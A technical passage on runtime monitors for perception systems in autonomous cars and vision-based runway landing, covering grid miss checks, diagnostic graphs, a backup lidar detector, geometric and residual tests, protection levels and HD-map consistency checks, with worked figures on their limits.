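Suppose lidar points from the near side of a car occupy a cell of width c_grid, and the car's entry in the object list shifts away from the vehicle. The miss rule raises an alarm only when the car's region no longer covers the cell. Along one axis of the grid, the shift may have to cross the whole cell and the safety margin δ, a distance of c_grid + δ. A diagonal shift can stay inside a square of that width for the length of its diagonal, which is √2 times the width. The uncertainty of the object's border adds to this distance. The smallest position error that the check is guaranteed to detect is therefore

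dx_min = √2·(c_grid + δ) + γ·ΔB

ΔB combines the uncertainties of the object's position and size, and γ is a safety factor, which Buerkle and colleagues set to 3.

Without the border term and with a margin of 0.1 metres, the limit is 0.42 metres for 0.2-metre cells and 0.85 metres for 0.5-metre cells. These limits are for the worst case, and most shifts are more favourable. In the experiments, the check became reliable at about 0.4 metres with the small cells and 0.7 metres with the large ones.

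The border term can affect the guaranteed limit more than cell size does. If position and size each have an uncertainty of 0.1 metres in both directions, ΔB is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28 metres. The limit includes three times this value, so it rises by 0.85 metres, to 1.27 metres with small cells and 1.70 metres with large ones. The check may still detect many errors of 1 metre, but detection is no longer guaranteed.

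Smaller cells lower the limit but require more computation. An area of 100 by 100 metres contains 40,000 cells of 0.5 metres or 250,000 cells of 0.2 metres. With 0.5-metre cells, the check averaged 18 milliseconds on a 2 GHz Intel Atom, a modest processor of the kind Buerkle and colleagues consider suitable for safety-certified monitors.

The guarantee applies only to objects that appear too far away. Laser pulses hit only the sides of an object that face the sensor, but the region covers the object's whole outline. If the rear of a 4.5-metre car is 20 metres ahead and the object list puts it at 17 metres, the region extends from 17 to 21.5 metres. It still covers the occupied cells at 20 metres, and the part closer than that doesn't affect either rule. The check can detect that a car has been placed too close only when the error exceeds the car's length. For a pedestrian half a metre deep,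 an error slightly larger than half a metre is enough.

Buerkle and colleagues argue that these errors are typically not critical, because a vehicle behaves more cautiously when an object seems closer. This argument is reasonable for an object straight ahead but less convincing for a lorry in the next lane, because the vehicle may swerve away from the lorry and hit a cyclist on the other side.

### Finding out which output is wrong

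If the camera shows an empty lane and the radar shows a stopped car, comparing their outputs reveals the conflict but not which sensor is wrong. Zhou and colleagues stress that a distorted camera image and a corrupted radar signal can produce the same disagreement.

Zhou and colleagues tested five networks that combine camera and radar, and found that disturbing the camera did much more damage than disturbing the radar. For example, adding ghost echoes to the radar data at the strongest setting lowered one network's mean average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, only from 0.575 to 0.537. They attribute this partly to the networks' reliance on the camera and partly to software that filters or discards radar measurements that don't fit the camera's predictions. This filtering protects against a faulty radar, but when the camera is wrong, it can remove correct radar measurements.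 A monitor should therefore compare the sensors' separate outputs before fusion.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a tie-breaker, which they have not tested. Software would predict the current scene from earlier time steps and check which sensor deviates more from the prediction. This could work well for a sudden fault, but it may favour the wrong sensor if the earlier scene already contained the error. If the fused output has omitted the stopped car for several frames, the software would predict an empty lane, which matches the camera's error and contradicts the radar.

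More modules can help identify which one is faulty. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021) adapt a theory of processors that test one another, which has been developed since the late 1960s. Their diagnostic graph has a node for each module, such as a camera detector, and an arrow from module i to module j if i tests j. A test may compare two object lists, compare a fused estimate with its inputs, or check that a measurement lies in a permitted range. The theory assumes that tests by correct modules give correct results, while tests by faulty modules can give any result.

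A graph with n modules is k-diagnosable if the test results always reveal exactly which modules are faulty, provided that no more than k are. This holds if and only if the graph meets three conditions:

- k is at most (n − 1)/2, so the faulty modules are always a minority.
- At least k other modules test each module.
- For every whole number p from 0 to k − 1, every group of n − 2k + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

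The last condition rules out graphs that have enough tests but in the wrong places.

With two modules, such as a camera and a radar, (n − 1)/2 is one half, so k is 0. Comparing them, however many times, cannot guarantee finding the faulty one.

With three modules, k can be 1. A ring of tests is enough, in which the camera detector tests the lidar detector, the lidar detector tests the radar and the radar tests the camera detector. The table shows the results if the monitor instead compares all three pairs:

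| Wrong outputs | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and lidar, with different errors | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and lidar, with the same error | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| All three, with the same error | Pass | Pass | Pass |

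If the camera and lidar networks make the same error, a consistency check between the sensors gives the same result as it would if the radar were faulty. Suppose an overturned lorry blocks the road, and both networks miss it because neither was trained on overturned lorries. The radar detects a large obstacle. A monitor designed for at most one faulty module will flag the radar as faulty, and a system that follows the majority will discard the only correct detection.

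A system needs at least five modules to identify two faulty ones, and seven to identify three. The theorem does not account for dependence between modules, so a common-cause error can still make all five wrong at once. It also assumes that correct modules always give correct test results, but occlusion and timing can make those results wrong.

Antonante and colleagues extend the graph over time by adding a copy of each module for every time step and tests between steps. They prove that extra tests never reduce the number of faults the graph can identify. Extending the graph helps with transient errors, but when errors persist, a majority of the modules must still be correct. For example, three modules over five steps give 15 nodes, and the graph can identify at most seven faulty ones. If two modules are wrong at every step, ten nodes are faulty, which exceeds that limit.

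### The Apollo study

In their later study, Antonante and colleagues applied diagnostic graphs to version 7 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They ran Apollo in a simulator through ten difficult scenarios, in daylight and darkness, rain and fog. The scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, another car cutting in, two turkeys walking onto the road, and an overturned truck blocking the lane, as in a real crash in Taiwan.

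The monitor covered four modules: the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the sensor fusion. Each output could have a missed or ghost object, a position error of more than 2.5 metres, or a wrong class. The monitor had three tests for each of the six pairs of outputs, or 18 in total.

The number of failures such a graph is guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable its tests are. If a test fails whenever one of the errors it covers is present, the graph can identify up to five failures. If a test may pass when everything it compares is wrong, the number drops to three. If a test may pass no matter which errors are present, the number drops to zero. Antonante and colleagues describe this last kind of test as the easiest to implement, so a practical system may have no guarantee.

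They therefore compared several ways of estimating which failures were present. One method searches for the smallest set of failures that could explain the failed tests. Another uses a factor graph, a statistical model, to learn from examples how reliable each test is and then search for the most likely set of failures. They also trained graph neural networks for the same task.

In the factor graph, the probability that a test passes is a product with one factor for each possible error. The factor is 1 − p_d if the error is present and 1 − p_a if it is absent, where p_d is the probability of detecting the error and p_a is the probability of a false alarm. Suppose p_d is 0.9 and p_a is 0.05 for both outputs in a comparison. The test then passes with a probability of about 90 percent if both outputs are correct, 9.5 percent if one is wrong and 1 percent if both are wrong. The last figure is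 far too low for common-cause errors, because the two wrong outputs agree and the test is likely to pass.

Antonante and colleagues compared these methods with two simple baselines. One treats every output and module involved in a failed test as faulty. The other ranks the modules by reliability, with radar first, then fusion, lidar and camera, and attributes each failed test to the lower-ranked module. The table shows accuracy for single time steps:

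| Method | Identifying the failures | Detecting whether any failure is present |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Best graph neural network for identification | 92.8% | 76.7% |
| Ranking by reliability | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Smallest explanation | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Everything involved is faulty | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The factor graph identified failures most accurately, but its lead over a fixed ranking was less than one percentage point. Raising an alarm whenever a test failed was better for detecting whether anything was wrong, because the factor graph sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. The more complicated method may therefore add little in a vehicle that uses the checks only to decide when to slow down.

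Accuracy also overstates the results because it counts every correct finding that a failure was absent. The factor graph's recall was only 67 percent, and its precision was 85 percent. A version of the factor graph that combined two time steps identified 74 percent of output failures in a scenario with a cyclist but 42 percent at an intersection with a school bus.

The evidence comes from only 1,650 samples taken 0.3 seconds apart, or about eight minutes of simulated driving. Antonante and colleagues divided the samples randomly into training and test data, so a test sample may come from 0.3 seconds before or after a training sample. Accuracy in unfamiliar scenarios could be considerably lower than on the test data.

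The factor graph is fast enough for practical use, taking 0.8 milliseconds for one time step and a few milliseconds for two, not counting the time taken by the detectors that produced the outputs.

### A simple detector as a backup

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) add one simple detector whose limits they can derive, instead of taking a vote among complex detectors. If the simple detector finds an obstacle that the main perception system has missed, and the vehicle could hit the obstacle before stopping, the vehicle brakes.

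The simple detector is a lidar algorithm named Depth Clustering, which contains no neural network. It does not classify objects, because the vehicle has to avoid a solid obstacle whatever it is. In each direction, the algorithm goes through the lidar points from the lowest beam upwards and calculates the slope between neighbouring points:

α = atan2(Δz, Δx)

Here Δz is the difference in height and Δx the horizontal distance. The slope is close to 0 degrees on a flat road and close to 90 degrees on the back of a car. If it changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm treats the upper point and everything above it as an obstacle.

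Bansal and colleagues prove that, on level ground and without measurement noise, the algorithm detects an upright obstacle if at least two beams hit it. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the slope from the last ground point to the obstacle must exceed 10 degrees for the algorithm to detect it. They extend the analysis to sloping surfaces, raised obstacles and noise.

For example, the main lidar in Waymo's public dataset has 64 beams spread over 20 degrees. If the beams were evenly spaced, they would be about 17 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and at least two would hit anything taller than about 33 centimetres. Only one might hit a person lying on the road, so detection would depend on the slope.

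The guarantee holds under the following conditions:

- Every beam that hits a solid surface within range returns a measurable echo. Fog, smoke, rain and very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can violate this condition.
- The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it. For Waymo's lidar, this means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one beam hits the ground in front of the obstacle. This excludes obstacles closer than 6.7 metres to Waymo's roof lidar, so other sensors have to cover that area.
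- The obstacle is tall and steep enough. For Waymo's lidar, the required height stays below half a metre throughout its 75-metre range.

The detection range determines how fast the vehicle can safely drive. If a is its braking deceleration, L the delay before it brakes and D the distance available for stopping, the maximum speed is

v_max = √((a·L)² + 2·a·D) − a·L

In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues use a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle height of 0.75 metres, and obtain a speed of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). At that speed, the vehicle needs 21 metres to stop. The simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres, but with 32 beams it cannot guarantee detection of such a low obstacle more than 21 metres away.

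The delay is optimistic, as Depth Clustering alone takes 40 milliseconds to process a large point cloud on an embedded computer. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, the limit falls to 56 km/h. Weather can also lower the limit. Bansal and colleagues give the rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With the original delay, the simulated vehicle could drive at no more than 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog.

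Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on real data from 16 clear-weather scenes in the Waymo dataset. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk and were not too close to the lidar. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none of them. In 153 cases they blamed an inaccurate label, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes. This is strong evidence that the detector finds such obstacles reliably in clear weather, although the same obstacles appear in many successive frames, so the number of independent tests is much smaller than 7,565.

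In the simulation, Bansal and colleagues deleted obstacles from the main system's output. At speeds below the limit, the outcomes were the same as for a vehicle that braked from the start. At higher speeds, the vehicle collided more often than one that braked immediately, because the simple detector sometimes found the obstacle too late.

The guarantee applies to stationary obstacles and to those moving away, but not to a pedestrian who walks into the vehicle's path. It also covers only missed obstacles. The analysis does not limit the number of false detections by the simple detector, each of which could cause needless emergency braking. The backup is not fully independent, because Apollo's own perception also uses lidar. An object that absorbs laser pulses may be invisible to both detectors.

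## Checks from camera geometry and surplus measurements

A monitor can detect some constant position errors using only one camera. On flat ground, an object's distance determines how far below the horizon it touches the road in the image. The monitor can therefore calculate the distance from the image and compare it with the distance in the object list.

### The ground-plane check

Suppose a camera looks straight ahead from a height h above a flat road, and a pedestrian stands at distance d. The line from the camera to her feet drops by h over that distance. The focal length f, measured in pixels, converts this slope into a position in the image, so her feet appear y pixels below the horizon:

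y = f·h / d

Solving for the distance gives

d = f·h / y

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera height of 1.5 metres, feet 50 pixels below the horizon mean a distance of 30 metres. If her box is b pixels tall, her height is

height = b·d / f

A pedestrian whose bounding box is 60 pixels tall at 30 metres is 1.8 metres tall. If the object list places her at 60 metres, she would have to be 3.6 metres tall. The monitor can raise an alarm because the two distances disagree or because no pedestrian is that tall. The check needs only one image, so it can detect a constant offset.

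The calculation depends on the position of the horizon and the shape of the road. The table shows what the monitor calculates for the same pedestrian, who is always 30 metres away and 1.8 metres tall:

| Situation | Feet below the assumed horizon | Calculated distance | Calculated height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct horizon, flat road | 50 px | 30 m | 1.8 m |
| Assumed horizon 5 px too low | 45 px | 33 m | 2.0 m |
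| Assumed horizon 5 px too high | 55 px | 27 m | 1.6 m |
| Road ahead rises by 2 percent | 30 px | 50 m | 3.0 m |
| Road ahead falls by 2 percent | 70 px | 21 m | 1.3 m |

A horizon error of 5 pixels corresponds to a camera tilt of only 0.3 degrees. If the car brakes for the pedestrian and its nose dips by 1 degree, everything in the image moves up by about 17 pixels. Software that still uses the old horizon will then calculate her distance as 46 metres.

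A change in slope has the same effect as a horizon error. If the road starts to rise by 2 percent in front of the car, the pedestrian's feet are 0.6 metres higher than the formula assumes and appear 20 pixels higher in the image. A constant slope causes no error, because the car and its camera tilt with the road.

The monitor's tolerance has to allow for these effects. An error of Δy pixels changes the calculated distance by roughly d²·Δy/(f·h), so a 5-pixel error changes it by 3 metres at a distance of 30 metres and by 12 metres at 60 metres. With a 5-pixel tolerance, the check can detect a dangerous error of 1 metre only within about 17 metres. It is better suited to large errors, such as the pedestrian reported at twice her true distance.

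The check also gives wrong results when the pedestrian's feet are hidden. If a parked car covers her lowest 50 centimetres, her box ends 33 pixels below the horizon instead of 50. The monitor then calculates a distance of 45 metres and a height of 1.95 metres. The height is plausible, so the error goes undetected, and the monitor may reject a correct distance of 30 metres.

### Rules on size, overlap and visibility

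The same geometry gives several simpler rules:

- **Size:** An object's calculated height and width must suit its class.
- **Horizon:** An object standing on a flat road must touch it below the horizon. The horizon also crosses every upright object at the height of the camera, so five sixths of a 1.8-metre pedestrian's box lies below it at any distance.
- **Overlap:** Two solid objects cannot occupy the same piece of ground. Their boxes may overlap in the image, but then the nearer object should hide part of the other.
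- **Visibility:** A camera cannot detect an object that something else hides completely. If a van 2.5 metres tall stands 15 metres ahead, the line of sight over its roof is 3.5 metres above the ground at 30 metres, so a new camera detection of a pedestrian directly behind the van is suspect.

Size rules have to be loose because people's heights vary. A rule that accepts heights from 0.8 metres for a toddler to 2.1 metres for a tall adult will accept a 1-metre-tall child who is 30 metres away but listed at 63 metres, since the child's calculated height at that distance is 2.1 metres. Shape rules can reject correct and important detections, such as a pedestrian lying on the road, who is wider than she is tall. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that such consistency checks tend to be highly application-specific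 and require expert knowledge.

A second camera allows a test for missed objects. Rahman and colleagues describe a method that uses the known geometry of a stereo pair to transfer each detection from one image to the other. With cameras half a metre apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian at 30 metres shifts by 17 pixels between the images. If the detector finds her in one image but not at the corresponding place in the other, it has probably missed her there. The test can't catch the error if the detector misses her in both images.

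### Testing surplus measurements

The ground-plane check works because the monitor has two values for one distance. When a system measures more quantities than it needs to determine its unknowns, software can find the values of the unknowns that best fit all the measurements. A residual is the difference between a measurement and the value the fit predicts for it.

Suppose three sensors measure the distance to the same car, each with random noise of 1 metre (one standard deviation). They report 30, 30 and 36 metres. The best fit is the average, 32 metres, so the residuals are −2, −2 and 4 metres. Dividing each by the noise and adding the squares gives

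4 + 4 + 16 = 24

If the sensors have only their normal noise, this squared residual follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each surplus measurement (three measurements minus one unknown). It then exceeds 5.99 only 5 percent of the time. A monitor with a limit of 5.99 raises an alarm when the squared residual is 24, a value that noise alone would reach about six times in a million.

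The result does not identify the faulty sensor, since readings of 30, 36 and 36 metres also give 24.

Small errors can also pass the check. An error of e metres in a single reading adds ⅔·e² to the squared residual, so without noise it reaches the limit at about 3 metres. An error of that size moves the average by 1 metre. Requiring fewer false alarms raises the limit and lets larger errors through.

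If all three sensors report 36 metres for a car that is 30 metres away, the average is 36 and every residual is zero, so the test passes even though the distance is wrong by 6 metres.

### Errors that leave the residual unchanged

The last example is a special case of a general result. In a linear model, the measurements z depend on the unknowns x as follows:

z = A·x + v + e

The matrix A describes how each unknown affects each measurement, v is normal noise and e is the error. Suppose that the error has the form e = A·c for some set of numbers c. The equation then becomes

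z = A·(x + c) + v

These are the measurements the system would receive if the unknowns were x + c. The fit therefore shifts by c, and the residual is the same as it would be without the error, however large c is. In the distance example, A is a column of three ones, so adding the same amount to all three readings does not change the residual.

There is no finite bound on the undetected error without assumptions about which errors can occur (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026, *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*). More measurements help only if the error affects them differently.

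The argument also applies to camera projection, even though projection is not linear. If a wrong set of measurements exactly matches what the camera would record from another position, no residual can reveal the error.

### From satellites to runway corners

Aircraft use the residual test in satellite navigation, where it is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver must solve for four unknowns (three coordinates and its clock error), so signals from five or more satellites provide surplus measurements. *Vision-Aided RAIM* (2015) added landmarks from camera images to the satellite measurements and improved the fault detection rate in simulation. Newer work applies the test to camera measurements alone.

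Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use a neural network that finds the four corners of a runway during the approach. The monitor works in four steps:

1. The network reports the position of each corner in the image, along with a standard deviation for each coordinate.
2. Software looks up the real positions of the corners and finds the pose (the aircraft's position and orientation) that fits the image best. Uncertain corners count for less.
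3. It calculates where the corners would appear from that pose and compares them with the network's corners.
4. It divides the differences by their standard deviations, adds the squares and compares the result with a chi-squared limit.

Four corners have eight image coordinates, and a pose has six unknowns. This leaves two surplus measurements, as in the distance example, so the same limit of 5.99 gives a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

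The data came from LARD, a public dataset of mostly synthetic runway images, with 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. The network used in the monitoring experiment had a mean error of 0.8 pixels. On the validation images, the squared residuals closely followed the chi-squared distribution.

Valentin and colleagues then imitated a mistake their network had made, placing the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. They report that the residuals for these cases were "clearly separated" from the normal ones in a plot. They give neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate, and they tested only this size of error.

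Whether the monitor detects such an error depends on the geometry and on the limit. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 7,350 pixels views a runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide from 1 kilometre before the near end, at a height of 150 metres. The mistake moves both far corners down by 13 pixels, but a pose 2.4 metres lower with a tilt of 0.14 degrees accounts for almost the entire shift. The main remaining evidence is that the far end looks about 4 pixels too wide. With noise of 1 pixel per coordinate, this adds roughly 10 to the squared residual. The monitor would usually catch the error with a limit of 5.99 but miss it with a limit of 23, which allows one false alarm in 100,000 tests. Missing it would do little harm here, because the calculated height is wrong by only 2.4 metres.

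### How strict the limit has to be

In *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, Thys, Macabiau and colleagues derive two requirements for a CAT I approach, the least demanding category of precision landing approach with ground or satellite guidance. The probability that the navigation system gives dangerously wrong information without a timely warning must not exceed 3.5 in 10 million per approach. The probability that it interrupts service, for example through a false alarm, must not exceed 1 in 10,000 over the last 15 seconds.

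With one independent test per second, a 5 percent false alarm rate would interrupt 54 percent of approaches in those 15 seconds. Even one false alarm in 100,000 tests would interrupt 1.5 in 10,000 approaches, slightly above the allowance for the entire navigation system. Thys and colleagues relax the requirement on the camera by using it only as a backup when satellite navigation fails. They also keep the two navigation solutions separate, so that camera errors cannot affect the satellite solution.

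The validation set is far too small to confirm rates like these. Even if the monitor raised no false alarms on the 1,261 images, the true rate could still be about 1 in 400. Valentin and colleagues describe splitting the images randomly between training and validation. Dario and colleagues, who worked with the same dataset, kept all images of each runway on one side of the split because images of the same runway are too similar. A network may therefore perform worse at an unfamiliar airport than validation on a random split suggests.

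The false alarm rate also depends on the standard deviations the network reports. Valentin and colleagues found them slightly too small and suggest increasing them by about 20 percent. Without that correction, the squared residual would be 1.44 times too large. The false alarm rate would rise from 5 to about 12 percent with a limit of 5.99, and from 1 to about 34 in 100,000 with a limit of 23. If the network reported standard deviations twice as large as they should be, the squared residual would shrink to a quarter, and the monitor would miss many more faults.

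Errors that affect all the corners together are even harder to detect. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated and can't detect perfectly correlated ones. For example, if a camera mount bends by 0.1 degrees, all four corners shift by nearly the same amount, which looks the same in the fit as a change in the aircraft's pitch. The network may also mark the corners of the wrong runway, a parallel one with the same dimensions. The four corners then fit together perfectly, but the calculated position is wrong by the distance between the runways.

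### Bounding the errors that pass

Since some errors always pass, aviation also requires a bound on how much damage they can do. This bound is the protection level. If it exceeds the largest error that is safe for the operation, the crew must use other instruments. Bruvik and colleagues calculate the bound for each component of the pose, such as height or sideways position:

protection level = g·λ + k·σ

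For each corner that could be wrong, g is the largest ratio of an error's effect on the pose to its effect on the residual. The factor λ is the size of the residual contribution that the test could still miss with the permitted probability. The last term allows for normal noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the calculated pose and k is set by the permitted risk.

They simulated the 3-kilometre runway described above with a noise of 1 pixel. The table shows the bound on the error along the direction of approach:

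| Distance to the runway | Known points on the runway | Aircraft orientation | Protection level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | Calculated from the image | Over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 | Known from other instruments | Below 140 m |
| 1 km | 4 | Calculated from the image | Over 400 m |
| 1 km | 20 | Calculated from the image | About 32 m |
| 1 km | 30 | Calculated from the image | Below 26 m |

The bounds are so wide along the approach because moving forward and tilting the camera change the image in nearly the same way. An independent orientation measurement removes this ambiguity and, at 2 kilometres, reduces the bounds to about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres in height. It would also help reveal the bent camera mount, because a change in the fitted pitch could no longer account for the shift.

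The bounds come from a linear approximation of the camera projection. An earlier paper, *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024), compared methods and found that a linear approximation was much faster than the alternatives but sometimes overconfident.

A bigger weakness is the assumption that corner errors are independent. With four corners, the method covers only one wrong corner at a time, because two correct corners are not enough to determine a pose. Covering two simultaneous faults takes at least five points. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner is wrong with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so two particular corners would be wrong together only once in 100 million images. But a network that mistakes a line across the runway for its far end gets both far corners wrong at once, as in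 the error that Valentin and colleagues injected. If this happened as often as a single wrong corner, its probability would be ten times the total risk of 1 in 100,000 that Bruvik and colleagues allow.

Bruvik and colleagues state that nobody has calibrated fault rates for such networks, whereas satellite navigation can draw on years of monitoring. Existing datasets offer limited help. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PASS* that LARD and similar collections consist mainly of individual images, without controlled disturbances or continuous measurements from an approach. Their simulator generates complete approaches with adjustable weather and sensor errors, and records the exact difference between detected and true runway features. Researchers could use it to measure how often several detected corners are wrong at once in simulation, although the rate on real approaches could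 differ.

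## Checks against a stored map

The runway monitor's stored map contains only the surveyed positions of four corners. Many self-driving cars carry a far more detailed high-definition (HD) map. An expectation taken from such a map is called a map prior, and it can reveal errors that are hard to find with other checks. For example, if a camera network misses a traffic light, a motion check has no track to examine, and a few lidar points from the housing aren't enough to identify the light. If the map records a light at that spot, the monitor can detect that the network's output lacks one.

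### What an HD map records

HD maps describe lanes, road edges and crosswalks, often to within centimetres. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) compares the maps that companies have published. Waymo's includes speed limits, speed bumps, and stop signs with the lanes they apply to, while Lyft's includes traffic lights and lane restrictions. *Generation of Training Data from HD Maps in the Lanelet2 Framework* (2024) also lists driving directions, yielding rules and the order in which lanes connect.

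A monitor can use this information for several checks:

- **Buildings:** A vehicle reported inside a building is probably in the wrong place.
- **Traffic lights:** Software can calculate where each mapped light should appear in the camera image. If the detector finds no light there, it may have missed one.
- **Lanes:** A detected lane should stay on the mapped road.
- **Direction:** If a car's reported heading is opposite to the direction of its lane, either the heading is wrong or the car is driving the wrong way.

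### Hard rules and soft expectations

The building check is close to a hard rule, because a car and a wall cannot occupy the same space. If a detected car violates the rule, the object list, the map or the vehicle's estimate of its own position must be wrong. But the rule needs exceptions for garages and roads that pass under buildings. It also needs a tolerance, because a small position error can make a car parked beside a wall appear to overlap it.

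Other map priors are soft, because real events can violate them. Most pedestrians are on pavements and crosswalks, but some cross elsewhere, as the woman killed in Tempe did. A monitor that deletes every pedestrian detection outside a crosswalk would remove some of the most important ones.

A soft expectation should change how much evidence the monitor requires. Suppose a detection at an average location has 4 to 1 odds of being a real pedestrian. If pedestrians are ten times rarer in the middle of the road, the odds there fall to 0.4 to 1, or 29 percent. A cluster of lidar points that is 20 times as likely with a real pedestrian as without one raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. If the software had set the initial probability to zero, no amount of lidar evidence could have raised it. Lambert and Hays warn that maps used as hard priors can lead to "confident but incorrect assumptions".

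Some traffic light detectors search only the parts of the image where the map predicts a light, which reduces false detections. *aUToLights* (2023), a paper on a multi-camera detection system, points out that such methods can't handle new lights that are missing from the map. Such a detector may miss a temporary light at roadworks even if it is clearly visible.

### Errors in the vehicle's own position

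To compare an output with the map, the monitor has to know where the vehicle is and which way it points. Estimating this is called localisation. A heading error moves distant objects sideways by

shift = distance × tan(heading error)

An error of 1 degree moves a point 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres, enough to place a pedestrian waiting on the pavement in the road. For the 1,000-pixel camera of the ground-plane check, the point shifts by 17 pixels, while a traffic light 30 centimetres wide spans only 6 pixels at that distance. The monitor therefore has to search well beyond the predicted spot, and at a large junction it may accept a neighbouring light as the expected one.

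Real localisation errors are often smaller. In *RTMap*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a system that locates a vehicle by matching camera images with a map. Its average heading error was 0.32 degrees, which shifts an object 50 metres away by 0.28 metres. But its estimate of the vehicle's position along the road was wrong by 0.63 metres on average and by more than 1.5 metres in a tenth of cases. This is accurate enough to flag a car reported deep inside a building, but not to decide whether a pedestrian near the edge of a crosswalk is on or off it.

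von Rueden, Wirtz and colleagues (2021), in *Street-Map Based Validation of Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, show how much a map check depends on localisation. Their method takes the pixels that a network labelled as road, converts them to a view from above and lays them over OpenStreetMap, a free map built by volunteers. It then calculates two measures:

IoS = overlapping area / road area reported by the network

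IoM = overlapping area / visible road area on the map

A low IoS indicates that the network reported road where the map has none, and a low IoM indicates that it missed road that is on the map. In one scene, the network labelled a parking area as road, and IoS was 88 percent and IoM 97 percent. In another, it missed a side street, and IoS was 94 percent and IoM 90 percent.

Even hand-labelled roads matched the map poorly at the recorded GPS positions, with an average overlap of 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Von Rueden and colleagues then searched nearby for the position where the labelled road best fitted the map, which raised the average to 0.88. They also discarded the half of the scenes with the worst fit. Their results therefore show that the check can find real network errors when the position and the map are good, but not what its coverage would be on the road, where there are no labels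 for correcting the position.

A vehicle could instead shift its estimated position until the detected lanes fit the map, but this can hide the error that the monitor is meant to detect. If the lane detector places every marking 1 metre too far left, the software can move the estimated position 1 metre to the right. The lanes will then match the map perfectly, and the error will leave the residual unchanged. The monitor needs a position that doesn't depend on the lane detector, for example from satellite navigation or from lidar measurements of buildings.

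### Is the detector wrong, or the map?

Even with perfect localisation, if the detector does not report a traffic light that is on the map, either it missed the light or the light is no longer there. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each.

Suppose the map is out of date at 0.5 percent of places, and that at those places the mapped light is gone. The detector misses 1 percent of the lights that are there, and it never reports a light that isn't. The probability that the detector is at fault when it finds no light is

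(0.995 × 0.01) / (0.995 × 0.01 + 0.005) = 0.67

The table shows the result for 100,000 mapped lights, along with the result for a better detector:

| | Detector misses 1 percent | Detector misses 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Light is there, but the detector misses it | 995 | About 100 |
| Light is gone | 500 | 500 |
| Total alarms | 1,495 | About 600 |
| Share of alarms caused by the detector | 67 percent | 17 percent |

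Detector errors cause about two in three alarms in the first case and one in six in the second. As detectors improve, map errors cause a larger share of the alarms.

The assumed 0.5 percent is realistic for a neglected map in some cities. Lambert and Hays divided six American cities into squares of 30 by 30 metres and counted changes to lanes and crosswalks over five months. About 0.7 percent of the squares changed in Pittsburgh, 0.5 percent in Washington and 0.07 percent in Palo Alto. They estimate that a vehicle is in a changed square about 5.5 times in 100,000. If the map were wrong about lights that rarely, even the better detector would cause about 95 percent of alarms. The likely cause of an alarm, a map error or a detector error, therefore depends on how well the map is maintained.

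Lorries or trees may also hide the light. If they hide 2 percent of the lights, the detector that misses 1 percent of visible lights causes only 28 percent of alarms. A monitor can rule out some of these cases by using lidar to check whether anything blocks the view.

Checking several images helps less than it seems to, because glare that hides a light in one image usually hides it in the next as well. A monitor that treats misses as independent would reduce the probability that the detector is at fault from 67 to 2 percent after two in a row, and would treat the light as gone. It could then dismiss a correct alarm and let the vehicle drive through a red light.

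The safest response to a mismatch with the map doesn't always assume the more likely explanation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that a vehicle could treat a traffic light as red if it is on the map but not detected. Most errors in the detector it discusses were missed lights rather than wrong colours, and they were far more frequent at long distances. A vehicle could therefore slow down early and get a better view before deciding whether to stop. If the light has been removed, stopping annoys passengers and may surprise the driver behind, but is usually less dangerous than driving through a red light.

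A map can also be wrong from the day it is published. *Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment* (2023) describes an intersection in the Lyft dataset where the map assigned a traffic light to the oncoming lanes instead of a left-turn lane. A vehicle relying on the map could have turned left on red. A check for missing lights would not have found this mistake, because the light was at its mapped position. The paper's method assigns lights to lanes by comparing vehicle movements with the detected colours of the lights.

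### Detecting map changes from sensor data

If software could reliably recognise outdated maps, a monitor could determine whether to trust the map or the network's output when they disagree. Lambert and Hays collected the first public dataset for this task. It contains 1,043 recordings of about 54 seconds each from six cities, and over 200 of them include real changes to lanes or crosswalks. They exclude temporary changes such as roadworks from the task because they consider them a matter for object detectors.

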